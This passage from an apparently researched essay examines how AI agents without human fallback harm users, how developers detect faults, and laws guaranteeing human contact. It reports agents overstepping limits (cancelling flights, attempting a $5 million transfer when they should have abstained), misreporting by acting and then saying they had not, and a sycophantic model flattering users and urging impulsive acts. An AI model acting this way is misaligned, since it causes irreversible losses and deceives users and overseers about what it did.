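Cursor had a much stronger reason than Air Canada to correct its error quickly. It could do so with a short post, and each hour of delay risked more cancellations. Air Canada had to pay one customer, whose complaint wasn't yet public. The model predicts that Cursor would act faster, but two cases can't prove that this explains why Cursor took three hours and Air Canada took fifteen months.

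The correction also depended on the story spreading. Goldman quotes another Cursor customer, Melanie Warrick, who kept getting an error in the coding agent. Support sent her the same reply, probably written by AI, several times, and she stopped using the agent. Her problem didn't visibly affect thousands of people, and nobody resolved it.

### Why actions are harder to undo than answers

Both chatbots gave wrong answers, and a wrong answer usually does harm only after someone acts on it. Until then, the user can check it or the company can correct it with another message. A correction before Moffatt bought the tickets could have prevented the loss. When an agent cancels a hotel room, however, the cancellation takes effect before the user hears about it. Reversing it may require access to the booking system, the authority to offer money, and the cooperation of a hotel that has done nothing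 wrong.

Time also matters more. Suppose there is a 20% chance each day that the hotel sells the cancelled room to somebody else. An employee who answers after one day has an 80% chance of getting the room back, and one who answers after three days has about a 51% chance.

Agents don't seem to take much account of whether a task would change anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version contains a single problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that should make the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have acted on, but held back correctly in only 59% of the others. They were no more reliable at holding back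 when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current agents may well do better.

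In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then said it hadn't. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 10% on tasks that involved changing something. This error is particularly bad for users who can't turn to a human for help, because someone who believes the agent left their booking alone has no reason to look for help until they discover otherwise, and by then it may be too late.

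Extra checks before an agent acts can prevent some of these errors. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider*, agents did better on risky requests when they matched the customer's words to the right records and split complicated changes into steps before saving anything. Some of the requests they handled better took only five or six customer messages and less than 50 seconds. A company could afford to include checks like these on a free plan, but they can't restore a booking that the agent has already cancelled.

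### When people add little

People also make many mistakes. In the Taobao data, people alone handled more than 98% of chats, and 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Some customers may only have been asking when their refund would arrive, but the figure is hardly evidence that people reliably settle cases. Workers also handled about three chats at once on average.

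A tired or hurried employee may approve whatever the agent proposes. If reviewers catch only half of its errors, sending them a case is worth half as much, and the efficient threshold in the example rises from 6% to 12%. If they catch none, review wastes money at any error rate. Pay can make this worse. Alibaba paid workers by volume alone for chats that were suitable for the agent, but by both volume and quality for other chats. This may have lowered their effort overall, but it can't explain why they tried harder with technical problems than with frustrated customers, since the pay was the same for both. Wang and colleagues also warn that staff who only take over failed AI chats could become emotionally exhausted and lose their skills.

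A good agent may make fewer errors than poorly trained call-centre staff. If the agent is wrong 9% of the time and the staff are wrong 15% of the time, sending the staff random cases makes service worse, even if their time is free. But customers who ask for a person aren't a random group. If half of those who object are right, an employee who is wrong 15% of the time would still correct most of the agent's errors in those cases.

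Losing access to human help does little harm when the errors are small or easy to reverse. It isn't worth paying $6 for a person to correct a $5 error, even when the error is certain. If a hotel allows free cancellation until the day before arrival, the agent can usually undo a mistaken booking itself. The user may also be able to get the error fixed another way, such as by asking the hotel's front desk.

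An agent can also limit the harm by declining to act. Suppose a customer loses $10 in time if the agent declines and they have to make a booking themselves, while a wrong booking costs them $100. Without human fallback, the agent should act only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The customer's expected loss is then at most $10 on a case that a person would have handled for $6, so the lack of a person costs no more than $4 on average. But for a traveller who needs a room tonight and can't easily find one alone, a refusal might cost $80, and the lack of a person could cost up to $74. In both cases the agent has to judge correctly when to decline, which the models in *AgentAbstain* often failed to do.

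## Do developers still hear about faults from users on cheaper plans?

Developers can still learn about many faults on cheaper plans, because users rate answers, complain in public and leave logs. Developers are most likely to miss a fault that is rare, looks like a success in the logs, or happens inside another company's product. The evidence on who complains comes mostly from airlines and consumer fraud, so applying it to AI plans is an inference.

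### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money without showing what went wrong. Complaints can carry that information, the complaint signal, to someone able to fix the fault.

Customers who can easily leave have less reason to complain, but the threat of leaving makes a company take complaints more seriously. Hirschman warned that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If a school gets worse and the most demanding parents move their children elsewhere, the school loses the parents who would have pushed hardest for improvement. It may then improve less than if nobody had been able to leave.

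Moving up to a premium tier is a similar kind of exit. Suppose 100 people on a $20 plan would each report a fault, and 60 of them move to a $100 plan that includes human help. Reports about the cheaper plan fall from 100 to 40, while the company's revenue rises by $4,800 a month. The company would see its sales fall if those 60 customers left altogether, but when they upgrade instead, it could easily conclude from the higher revenue that its plans are working well.

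However, the 60 users who upgraded can still complain to the same company. If both plans use the same model, these users may well report the fault that made them leave the cheaper plan. Hirschman's warning therefore applies fully only to faults in the parts of the service that differ between the plans.

### Complaints about late flights

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested when customers use voice. They collected about 3.9 million tweets to or about seven American airlines from August 2012 to July 2014, and found the user's home city for roughly a third of them. For each city, they compared the number of tweets about an airline with the number of its flights there that were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late. Because they compared airlines in the same city on the same day, bad weather and the growth of Twitter can't easily explain their results.

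When an airline's daily delays and cancellations rose by one standard deviation, tweets about the airline rose by 0.078 standard deviations, a small but consistent effect. The effect was about 85% larger where the airline ran 30–50% of flights than where it ran less than 15%, and more than twice as large where it ran over half.

Gans and colleagues explain this with a model in which complaining is part of an unwritten bargain. The customer takes the trouble to report a problem, and the company makes a concession to keep them. The bargain works only if the concession is worth more to the customer than the trouble of complaining, and costs the company less than the future profit from keeping them. A dominant airline earns more from each customer, so it can afford larger concessions.

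The same reasoning suggests that users on cheap AI plans will complain less, since the company loses little if they leave. If a free user would spend $10 worth of time complaining but will bring in only $5 of profit, the company won't offer enough to make complaining worthwhile.

The airlines' behaviour fits this account. They publicly answered 21% of tweets, and were more likely to answer people who lived in cities they dominated or who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. People whose first tweet got an answer were also more likely to tweet at the airline again. That could partly be because keen Twitter users write the kind of tweets that airlines answer. Gans and colleagues also couldn't see private replies. But if answers encourage people to complain again, a company that ignores users on its cheap plan will hear less from them about later faults.

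### Who complains to the authorities?

Some communities complain much more than others. In *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, Raval (2019) analysed 7.1 million complaints that Americans made from 2014 to 2018 to government agencies and the Better Business Bureaus, which are private organisations that handle complaints. He matched the complaints to census data for 28,604 zip codes and estimated the effect of each community characteristic on complaint rates, holding the others constant.

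The estimated complaint rate was 55% higher in areas where everyone had a college degree than in areas where nobody did. It was 30% higher in areas with a median income of $70,000 than in areas with a median income of $20,000, but did not rise further at higher incomes. It was 43% higher in entirely Black areas than in areas with no Black residents, and 37% lower in entirely Hispanic areas than in areas with no Hispanic residents.

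A high complaint rate can mean that people suffer more harm or that they are more willing to complain. To separate the two, Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared complaints with lists of victims in nine legal cases. Complaints per victim fell by 61% as the Black share of an area's population rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share.

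Complaint counts can therefore be badly misleading. They make heavily Black areas look only slightly worse affected by fraud than areas with few Black residents, but Raval's estimates imply that people in heavily Black areas fall victim more than three times as often. An AI developer that counted reports by plan would similarly underestimate the faults users encounter on cheap plans if those users reported a smaller share of them. Raval's results don't show that they do, because he compared places, not pricing plans, and many well-off graduates use free AI.

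Victims also seem more likely to complain when they lose more money. In the five cases where they lost an average of roughly $30 to $110, between 0.35 and 7.3 of every 1,000 complained. In the four where they lost about $500 or more, between 28 and 144 of every 1,000 did. The cases differed in other ways too. The loss from a wrongly cancelled hotel room would usually be closer to those in the first group.

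Making complaints easier to file can help. In October 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, cut its online complaint form from seven steps to two and told visitors that reporting would protect their community. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, found that completed complaints rose by 28%. The number of visitors didn't rise, but more of the people who started a complaint finished it. The complaints were 36% shorter, yet more of them named the company involved. The new form didn't close the gap in complaints between white and minority consumers, so the effort of filing can't be the only reason some groups complain less.

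### How long does a fault go unnoticed?

Suppose a fault in a booking agent affects 500 sessions a month on a cheap plan, and the company investigates once it has five reports. If 10% of those users reach a person and staff log 40% of their cases, 20 reports arrive each month. The company starts investigating after about a week, by which time the fault has affected roughly 125 sessions.

Now suppose the plan has no human help. If 1% of the affected users report the fault another way, such as in a public post, and someone logs 10% of those cases, the company gets one logged report every two months. It takes ten months to collect five, and by then 5,000 sessions have gone wrong.

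In general, if a fault strikes $N$ sessions a month, a share $r$ of users get through to someone, and that person logs a share $\ell$ of the cases, the number of months until $k$ reports have arrived is on average

$$T = \frac{k}{N r \ell}.$$

All of these figures are invented, so the table varies them.

| Situation | Reports a month | Time until five reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human help | 20 | About a week |
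| No human help | 0.5 | 10 months |
| No human help, but someone logs 40% of the cases | 2 | 2.5 months |
| No human help, but 2% of users press a button that logs every report | 10 | About two weeks |
| No human help, fault strikes 5,000 sessions a month | 5 | 1 month |
| No human help, fault strikes 50 sessions a month | 0.05 | More than 8 years |

Losing human help matters much less for common faults, because so many users encounter them that developers soon receive five reports even if only a tiny share of users report the problem. With a good reporting button, developers could also detect a fault almost as fast as they would through human help, at very little cost, but the button wouldn't help users who had lost a room get it back.

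The 1% figure is uncertain. It is higher than the share of victims who complained in any of Raval's five cases with small losses. But those complaints went to authorities, and people are more likely to complain elsewhere. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) reports that American fraud victims surveyed told someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. Only about 5% complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureaus.

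Assuming that the alarm counts reports with no time limit also favors the company. Many monitoring systems are triggered by a cluster of reports within a fixed period. If the alarm needs five reports in a calendar month, and reports arrive independently, an average of 20 a month will almost always set it off. At an average of one report every two months, the chance of an alarm in any given month is about 1 in 5,800.

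Reports of a real fault also arrive mixed in with other complaints. Suppose staff normally log 100 other booking complaints a month, give or take about 10. A fault that adds 20 more might stand out. If the company removes human help and all complaints fall in the same proportion, the usual 100 drop to 2.5 a month, and the fault adds only one report every second month, which looks like chance.

### What premium users' reports can fix

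If several plans share a model, reports from premium users can lead to a fix for everyone. Suppose the same fault also occurs in 100 premium sessions a month, and premium users still have human help. They file four reports a month, so the company has five reports after about five weeks. Users on the cheap plan wait longer than they would if they had human help themselves, but far less than ten months.

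A recent case shows how much paying users can contribute. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Some used exit as well as voice by cancelling their subscriptions, and an executive at the chip company AMD called the agent "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the agent forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it told the agent to write less, which made its code worse.

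The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. Anthropic says it was able to find the causes because users sent reports through a feedback command or posted specific examples online. By April 20 it had fixed all three problems for every user.

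The case supports the argument that vocal customers protect quieter ones. But two plans can share a model and still have different faults. All three faults in this case were in the settings and software around the model, and businesses that used the same models through Anthropic's API weren't affected.

A company might give its cheap plan a smaller model, less reasoning or a usage limit that stops the agent halfway through a task. Premium users wouldn't see the faults these cause. They may also use the agent for different things than people on the cheap plan do. If an agent mishandles refunds to prepaid cards, businesses that pay with company credit cards may never find out. The more the cheap plan and its users differ from the premium ones, the less the company can rely on premium users' reports to find faults that affect the cheap plan's users.

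### Logs and ratings

A developer can also look for faults without waiting for reports. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses AI models to find patterns across large numbers of conversations. A model first summarises each conversation. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model names the clusters and arranges them from broad topics to narrow ones. Staff can browse the clusters without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy.

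Analyzing conversations with Clio can reveal problems on a free plan that no user reports. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way, which were producing spam through the free version of Claude, and banned them. Soon after launching Claude's ability to operate a computer, Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations where Claude was doing so, to look for risks the company hadn't anticipated.

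But Clio can miss rare faults. To protect privacy, it normally discards clusters with few accounts or conversations, for example fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacks against Clio. Suppose a fault affects 500 out of 50 million conversations a month. A random sample of a million would contain about ten of them, too few to meet that threshold. Anthropic's safety investigations skip this filter, but the examples Anthropic has published mostly involve people misusing Claude rather than Claude making mistakes.

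Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81 in 2024, so analysing all 50 million would have cost about $24,000 if the cost grew in proportion. A bigger obstacle than cost is that Clio can analyse only what is in the conversation, where a wrong hotel cancellation can look just like a correct one. If the traveller comes back and tells the agent it cancelled the wrong room, the log contains a complaint, even though no employee received it. A company that searched its logs for messages like this could recover some of the complaints it lost by removing human help. It would still miss the travellers who gave up or complained to the hotel.

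Ratings are another substitute, but they can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Some expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

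OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. The ratings had helped to cause the fault and had not revealed it, but ordinary use exposed it quickly because the sycophancy was visible in conversations and the product was very widely used. A rare booking error affects few people and isn't visible in the conversation, and a traveller might even give the confirmation a thumbs-up before noticing the date.

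### Whose conversations can developers use?

Users of free plans are often more visible to the developer than business customers are. The table shows when companies may use conversations to improve their models.

| Plan | When the company may use conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | By default, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, and OpenAI's API | Only if the organisation opts in |
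| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it; also for safety work if a conversation is flagged |
| Claude's business plans and API | Only if the customer sends feedback or otherwise agrees |
| Google's Gemini API, paid use | Not for improving products |

The ChatGPT rules come from OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives its rules for individuals, and a separate Anthropic page covers businesses. The last row follows a 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

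OpenAI and Anthropic set different defaults for personal and business use, so someone paying for ChatGPT Pro has the same default as a free user. These rules don't fully determine what a developer may look at. Anthropic, for instance, excluded business customers from Clio's published results but runs some safety investigations on API traffic.

A free ChatGPT user with little prospect of reaching a person may still give OpenAI more evidence of a fault than an employee on an Enterprise plan. The employee's organisation can contact OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI doesn't train on the employee's conversations by default. The users most likely to go unheard are those on another company's cheap plan. For example, a travel site that runs its agent through an API can withhold human help from its customers, and by default the model's developer won't use their conversations to improve its models either.

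### Where reports stop

When the developer and deployer are separate companies, a case that reaches an employee still has to be passed on. The deployer's staff have to log it, trace the fault to the model rather than to their own instructions, and tell the developer. If half the cases pass each of these three steps, the developer hears about one in eight of the cases that reached an employee.

Developers could learn of faults more directly if customers shared their data. OpenAI lets API customers share their inputs and outputs, for one project or the whole organisation, according to its help pages. When someone on an Anthropic business plan rates an answer, the company stores the entire conversation, except for raw content from connected services such as Google Drive that nobody copied into the chat. If an agent had looked up the two hotel bookings through such a connection, the stored conversation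 might lack the records that reveal the mistake. Anthropic also separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, which protects privacy but presumably makes it hard to ask the user what happened next. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons.

Deployers can also report faults through account managers or engineers they know at the developer. A large deployer has good reason to do so, since the faults affect its own customers. These conversations are private, so outsiders can't tell how many reports reach the developer this way.

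Combining reports would help most with faults that are rare at any one company. Suppose ten travel sites use the same model and a fault affects 50 sessions a month at each. At the same rates as before, each site with human help gets two reports a month and takes two and a half months to collect five. If all ten sites passed their reports to the developer, it would have five in about a week. Without human help, each site would take more than eight years to collect five, and the developer would take ten months even if it received every report.

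### People who are nobody's customer

An agent can also harm people who have no plan. It might email a confidential file about someone to a stranger, or book every table at a small restaurant for a party that doesn't exist. The restaurant owner has no chat window, rating button or support contact for reporting this to the company that sells the agent, and may not know that an agent made the booking.

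A restaurant owner with a complaint about an agent's booking can take it to the agent's user, if the owner can identify them, but the user then has to pass it on. If the user's plan doesn't include human help, the complaint may never reach the developer, even though the owner didn't choose the plan and gained nothing from its low price. The developer may not find the fault in its logs either, because the agent completed the booking and the user may have had no reason to object.

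A developer could take reports from anyone, without requiring an account or proof of purchase. The FTC set a precedent when it began to speak of "reports" instead of "complaints", partly to include problems that people noticed but didn't lose money from, as Grosz and Raval explain. An open channel would attract false and duplicate reports, as the CFPB's has, so the developer would need people or software to check them.

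### Proposals for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Developers would run programmes modelled on bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for finding security holes. These programmes would cover many more kinds of flaw, and legal safe harbours would protect researchers who take part. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies it might concern, because some flaws occur in models from several developers. Longpre told Stanford University's HAI institute that AI companies' systems for finding and fixing flaws lag "far behind other fields", such as cybersecurity.

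The shared infrastructure would directly address the problem of the ten travel sites. The rest would mainly help skilled people who look for flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls on developers to invest in the needs of independent researchers. A holidaymaker with a cancelled room is unlikely to write a reproducible flaw report. But researchers could deliberately test cheap plans, including for faults that premium users never meet, and one careful report might be more useful than five vague complaints.

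HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, has publicly backed the proposal. Cohen and Sherrets say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the company took part in a workshop whose discussions led to the paper. Its support therefore isn't independent, and doesn't show how far AI developers have adopted the idea.

Publishing reports might give developers a stronger reason to act on them. The CFPB began publishing complaints about banks in 2013. Dou and Roh found in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* that mortgage applications then fell more at banks with more mortgage complaints in the local market, especially where banks competed harder for borrowers. Unusually high complaint numbers also returned to normal faster after publication. AI companies might respond to the same pressure, but if the public compared them by the number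 of reports, a company could improve its standing by making faults harder to report.

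## Do laws that guarantee a human stop this?

Laws that guarantee a human only partly stop this. A California law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 requires large companies to try to connect paying customers with a person within 15 minutes. But it leaves out free services, lets companies answer premium customers faster, and doesn't require that the person be able to fix the problem. Some European rules require free access to someone with authority, but mostly for particular decisions, such as refusing a loan or suspending an account.

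### What a minimum standard does to a cheap plan

A law that guarantees human help sets a minimum quality for what companies can sell. In *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987) studied minimum quality standards as a remedy for a monopolist who worsens its cheap versions. A standard raises the quality of the cheapest version, but the monopolist may then stop serving some of the people who bought it.

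The booking example can show when each effect dominates. The company charged 43 for the plan with human fallback and 18 for the plan without it. Suppose that a law requires the cheaper plan to include human help in a certain share of the cases that need a person, and that half as much help is worth half as much to each user. The table gives the best prices for selling both plans to 100 high users and either 100 or 300 low users, if human help costs the company nothing.

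| Share of cases the law covers | Price of cheap plan | Price of premium plan | Revenue with 100 low users | Revenue with 300 low users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 43 | 6,100 | 9,700 |
| 25% | 18.50 | 37.25 | 5,575 | 9,275 |
| 50% | 19 | 31.50 | 5,050 | 8,850 |
| 75% | 19.50 | 25.75 | 4,525 | 8,425 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The company can always drop the cheap plan, charge high users 50 and earn 5,000. With 100 low users, it will do so once the law covers more than about 52% of cases, leaving the low users with no service. With 300 low users, it keeps serving them even if the law covers every case.

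In this example the savings go to the high users. When the law covers half the cases, they pay 11.50 less, because the improved cheap plan is a better alternative for them. Low users pay 1 more for help that is worth 1 more to them. In a real market low users would differ from one another, so some would be better off and others would stop buying.

Costs weaken the case for a standard. If full human help costs 3 a month per user and there are 300 low users, a law covering every case costs the company 2,600 and saves high users 2,300. The net loss is 300 because each low user gets help that costs 3 but is worth only 2 to them. The law would still be worthwhile if each low user's access were worth more than 1 a month to other people, for example because their reports got faults fixed.

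The company could also worsen something the law doesn't cover. For example, it could give the cheap plan full human help but a weaker AI model, making the plan worth 27 to a high user and 19 to a low user. If there are 100 users of each type and the help costs nothing to provide, the company can charge 42 for the expensive plan and 19 for the cheap one and earn 6,100, as much as before the law. Low users keep their service and gain access to a person, but their agent presumably makes more mistakes.

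Competition can strengthen the case for a minimum quality standard. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) modelled two firms that choose their quality and then compete on price. A suitable standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the products more alike and intensifies price competition. More people buy, and all customers gain. But Ronnen assumed that better quality is a fixed cost, which fits software better than support staff. Valletti (2000) found that a mild standard reduces total welfare if the firms compete by choosing how much to sell instead of what to charge.

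### Whom does California's law cover?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1609, on September 28, 2026 (Newsroom America, *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The final text applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far above that threshold, but many of the smaller companies that sell AI support agents are probably below it.

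A customer is a person whose account address is in California. The law exempts channels that a company reserves for dealing with other businesses, so it probably does little for an employee whose company bought the agent. It also applies separately to each company. A large travel site would have to offer human help to the traveller with the wrong cancellation, but a small one wouldn't, even if both used the same developer's model.

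The law also exempts hospitals, credit-reporting agencies, and phone and water services that comply with the state utilities commission's own rules. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) objects that these exemptions protect "the worst offenders". That objection is fair for credit reporting, which is the source of most complaints to the CFPB.

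The telecom exemption seems narrower than Doctorow suggests. It covers only services that are subject to the commission's order and comply with it. The order's new answering rule doesn't cover mobile or broadband service, so those customers may still be able to rely on AB 1609.

### Does a free plan exempt the paid ones?

The law defines services as those a customer has paid for or will pay for. It excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" to people who could pay or upgrade later.

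The exclusion clearly leaves out people on free plans. Read literally, it could cover all of ChatGPT, including paid subscriptions, because ChatGPT as a whole is a service that offers a free option. The same would be true of Claude and many other AI products.

The exclusion probably covers only free plans. The words "parts of services" suggest that the law can apply to some parts of a product and not others. This reading also gives the exclusion a purpose, because without it, someone on a free plan who might upgrade could argue that they "will" pay.

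The bill's history supports the same reading. In April 2026 a business coalition objected that the bill wasn't limited to paid services, in a letter published as the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). The definition appears in the version of April 14, five days after the letter, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). It looks like a reply to the objection, which was about free services, not paid plans with a free version.

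A court could still prefer the literal reading. Companies would then have a perverse incentive to add a free plan, because doing so would exempt them from providing human help to paying customers.

Even if the exclusion covers only free plans, it permits the largest gap between tiers, because a company can give free users an agent that can act for them and nobody to contact when it goes wrong. The exclusion may also discourage very cheap paid plans, since a company that charged even $1 a month would have to provide a person.

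### What can a paying customer demand?

A company must let customers ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, using commonly understood commands or menu choices, which should include saying "human" to a phone bot. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. These duties apply during its regular business hours.

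A fifteen-minute wait is short enough for most errors, but the wait for an appointment may be too long. If a traveller asks for a human on Friday afternoon and gets an appointment for Monday, the hotel may have already sold the cancelled room by then.

After connecting a caller, the company must try to keep each hold below 15 minutes and the total waiting time below an hour. These limits would restrain a company that kept callers on hold to make them give up, but they don't forbid deliberate delay. A company could answer premium customers at once and aim to answer everyone else after 14 minutes, although a prosecutor might question its good faith.

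The 15-minute limit may not cover written support. It doesn't apply if "the request or connection" is by email, web form or voicemail. If a chatbot passes a case to an employee who replies by email, the company can argue that no deadline applies. Anthropic, whose staff reply in writing, might be able to argue this. But a company without phone support must still offer some way to connect "promptly" with a person, so relying on slow emails would be risky.

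The law doesn't require the employee to have any particular authority. It defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support for the company. In June the California Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would qualify, or only one who could resolve the issue. The final text leaves this unclear. A company could quickly connect customers to someone who can only explain the cancellation policy, much like the first level of staff in Dukes and Zhu's model. The law also includes nothing about fees, so it doesn't clearly stop a company from charging for the contact.

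### What happens if a company doesn't comply?

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law gives customers no way to recover a lost room or a wrong payment.

How much the penalties deter companies depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a company saves $10 each time it refuses a customer's request for human help. If each refusal is a violation with a $10,000 penalty, refusing loses money once prosecutors penalise more than 1 in 1,000 refusals. But if a court treats a year of refusals as one initial violation, the company saves $1 million by refusing 100,000 requests and pays at most $5,000.

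A company has a defence if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. The coalition wanted to remove the requirement about design and intention, but lawmakers kept it. That could matter for deliberate delays, because a company that planned its staffing so that customers on the cheap plan would usually wait an hour would struggle to show that it intended to comply.

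Evidence of violations may be hard to get. Doctorow points out that California bans recording a conversation without everyone's consent, so a customer who records a call to prove one could get into legal trouble. Prosecutors could ask companies for their waiting times, but the law doesn't require companies to publish them.

An early draft would have required companies to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help from a person. The Assembly committee's summary of the April 14 version no longer includes it. The process would have captured the agent's errors only incidentally, but it would have left some record of the people who gave up on reaching staff. The final law doesn't require companies to log errors or report them to the AI model's developer.

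### Are the industry's objections convincing?

The business coalition argued that the law would be very expensive and that customers would pay for it through higher prices. This is plausible, though the coalition's letters give no cost estimate. The theory also suggests some cheap plans could disappear. The revenue threshold and the exclusion of free plans reduce the risk for small companies and free users, but not for people on a large company's cheapest paid plan.

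The Reason Foundation objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the original limits, 5 minutes to reach a person and 10 minutes of waiting in total, ignored routine fluctuations in demand. A company that gets 60 10-minute requests in an average hour and 180 in its busiest needs at least 10 staff for the average hour and 30 for the peak. The final law mostly addresses this objection by letting companies offer appointments when they are busy.

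Appointments also let companies put urgent cases first. The coalition feared that one deadline for everyone would stop companies from prioritizing fraud or emergencies. Under the final law, a company can immediately connect a customer to a person if the customer's agent has just sent money to the wrong account, and offer a next-day appointment to someone with a routine question.

The coalition also warned that rushed staff would make mistakes. One of its examples is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. An employee who hurries the identity checks could hand the money to a thief. The law limits the wait but not the length of the conversation, so the employee may take as long as necessary, although other customers in the queue still put some pressure on the employee to finish.

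InternetWorks, an association of online companies, objected to applying the same rules to every kind of service, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). It feared that offering a chatbot to a few users could oblige a company to provide people for all its users, and that companies would return to help pages and forums instead. The final law makes it harder to avoid this duty by dropping chatbots, since a large business must offer paying customers a person whether or not it uses a chatbot.

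Doctorow replies to the industry that companies can avoid hiring more staff by making fewer mistakes, and that customers will freely choose good chatbots. In the second argument, Doctorow overlooks that the company pays for the contact, so a customer who values talking to a person only $1 more than using a chatbot will ask for a person even if that costs the company $10. In one company's survey of 594 consumers, cited by the Senate committee, 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. At Taobao, however, people added little to solving the cases that the AI agent could finish.

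A narrower right would avoid some of this cost. According to Contact Center Pipeline, California's food delivery law, AB 578, guarantees customers access to a person when there is an active dispute about money, service or responsibility. A similar rule for AI agents could cover cases where the agent had spent money or done something the user couldn't undo. Companies would then have an incentive to dispute whether a case qualified, and a customer might need a person to resolve that dispute as well.

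### European rules about particular decisions

Existing law guarantees human oversight of some automated decisions but not of customer service in general. Before the European Commission proposed new consumer rules, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued more broadly that the law already guaranteed human oversight where automation is involved.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that a company makes entirely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing an online loan application. If the company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such decisions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, normally free of charge. European data protection authorities advise in their guidance that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to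 change the decision.

This is close to human escalation, but it probably wouldn't help the traveller with the wrong cancellation, because the agent made a mistake in carrying out an instruction rather than a decision about the traveller. Losing one hotel room may also not be significant enough to qualify.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms' decisions to remove content or to suspend users or their accounts. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. Small companies are generally exempt.

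Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance. Since June 2026, it has given consumers who use online tools such as chatbots a right to human intervention before they sign a contract, and afterwards in justified cases. The right is mainly meant to help people understand what they are buying, so the directive doesn't require that the employee who responds be able to reverse a payment.

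News reports can make this right sound much broader than it is. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson) describes new rules for "shoppers" in Ireland. The Irish Department of Finance is implementing them, so they are probably the rules on financial services. Those wouldn't cover someone whose shopping agent ordered the wrong coat.

The EU's AI Act imposes the strongest duties, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output or stop it, and the deployer must give them the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the developer about serious incidents. An ordinary booking agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

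Those duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The Act also protects the people a system affects, but it doesn't give each of them a right to speak to whoever oversees the system.

### Spain's broader guarantee

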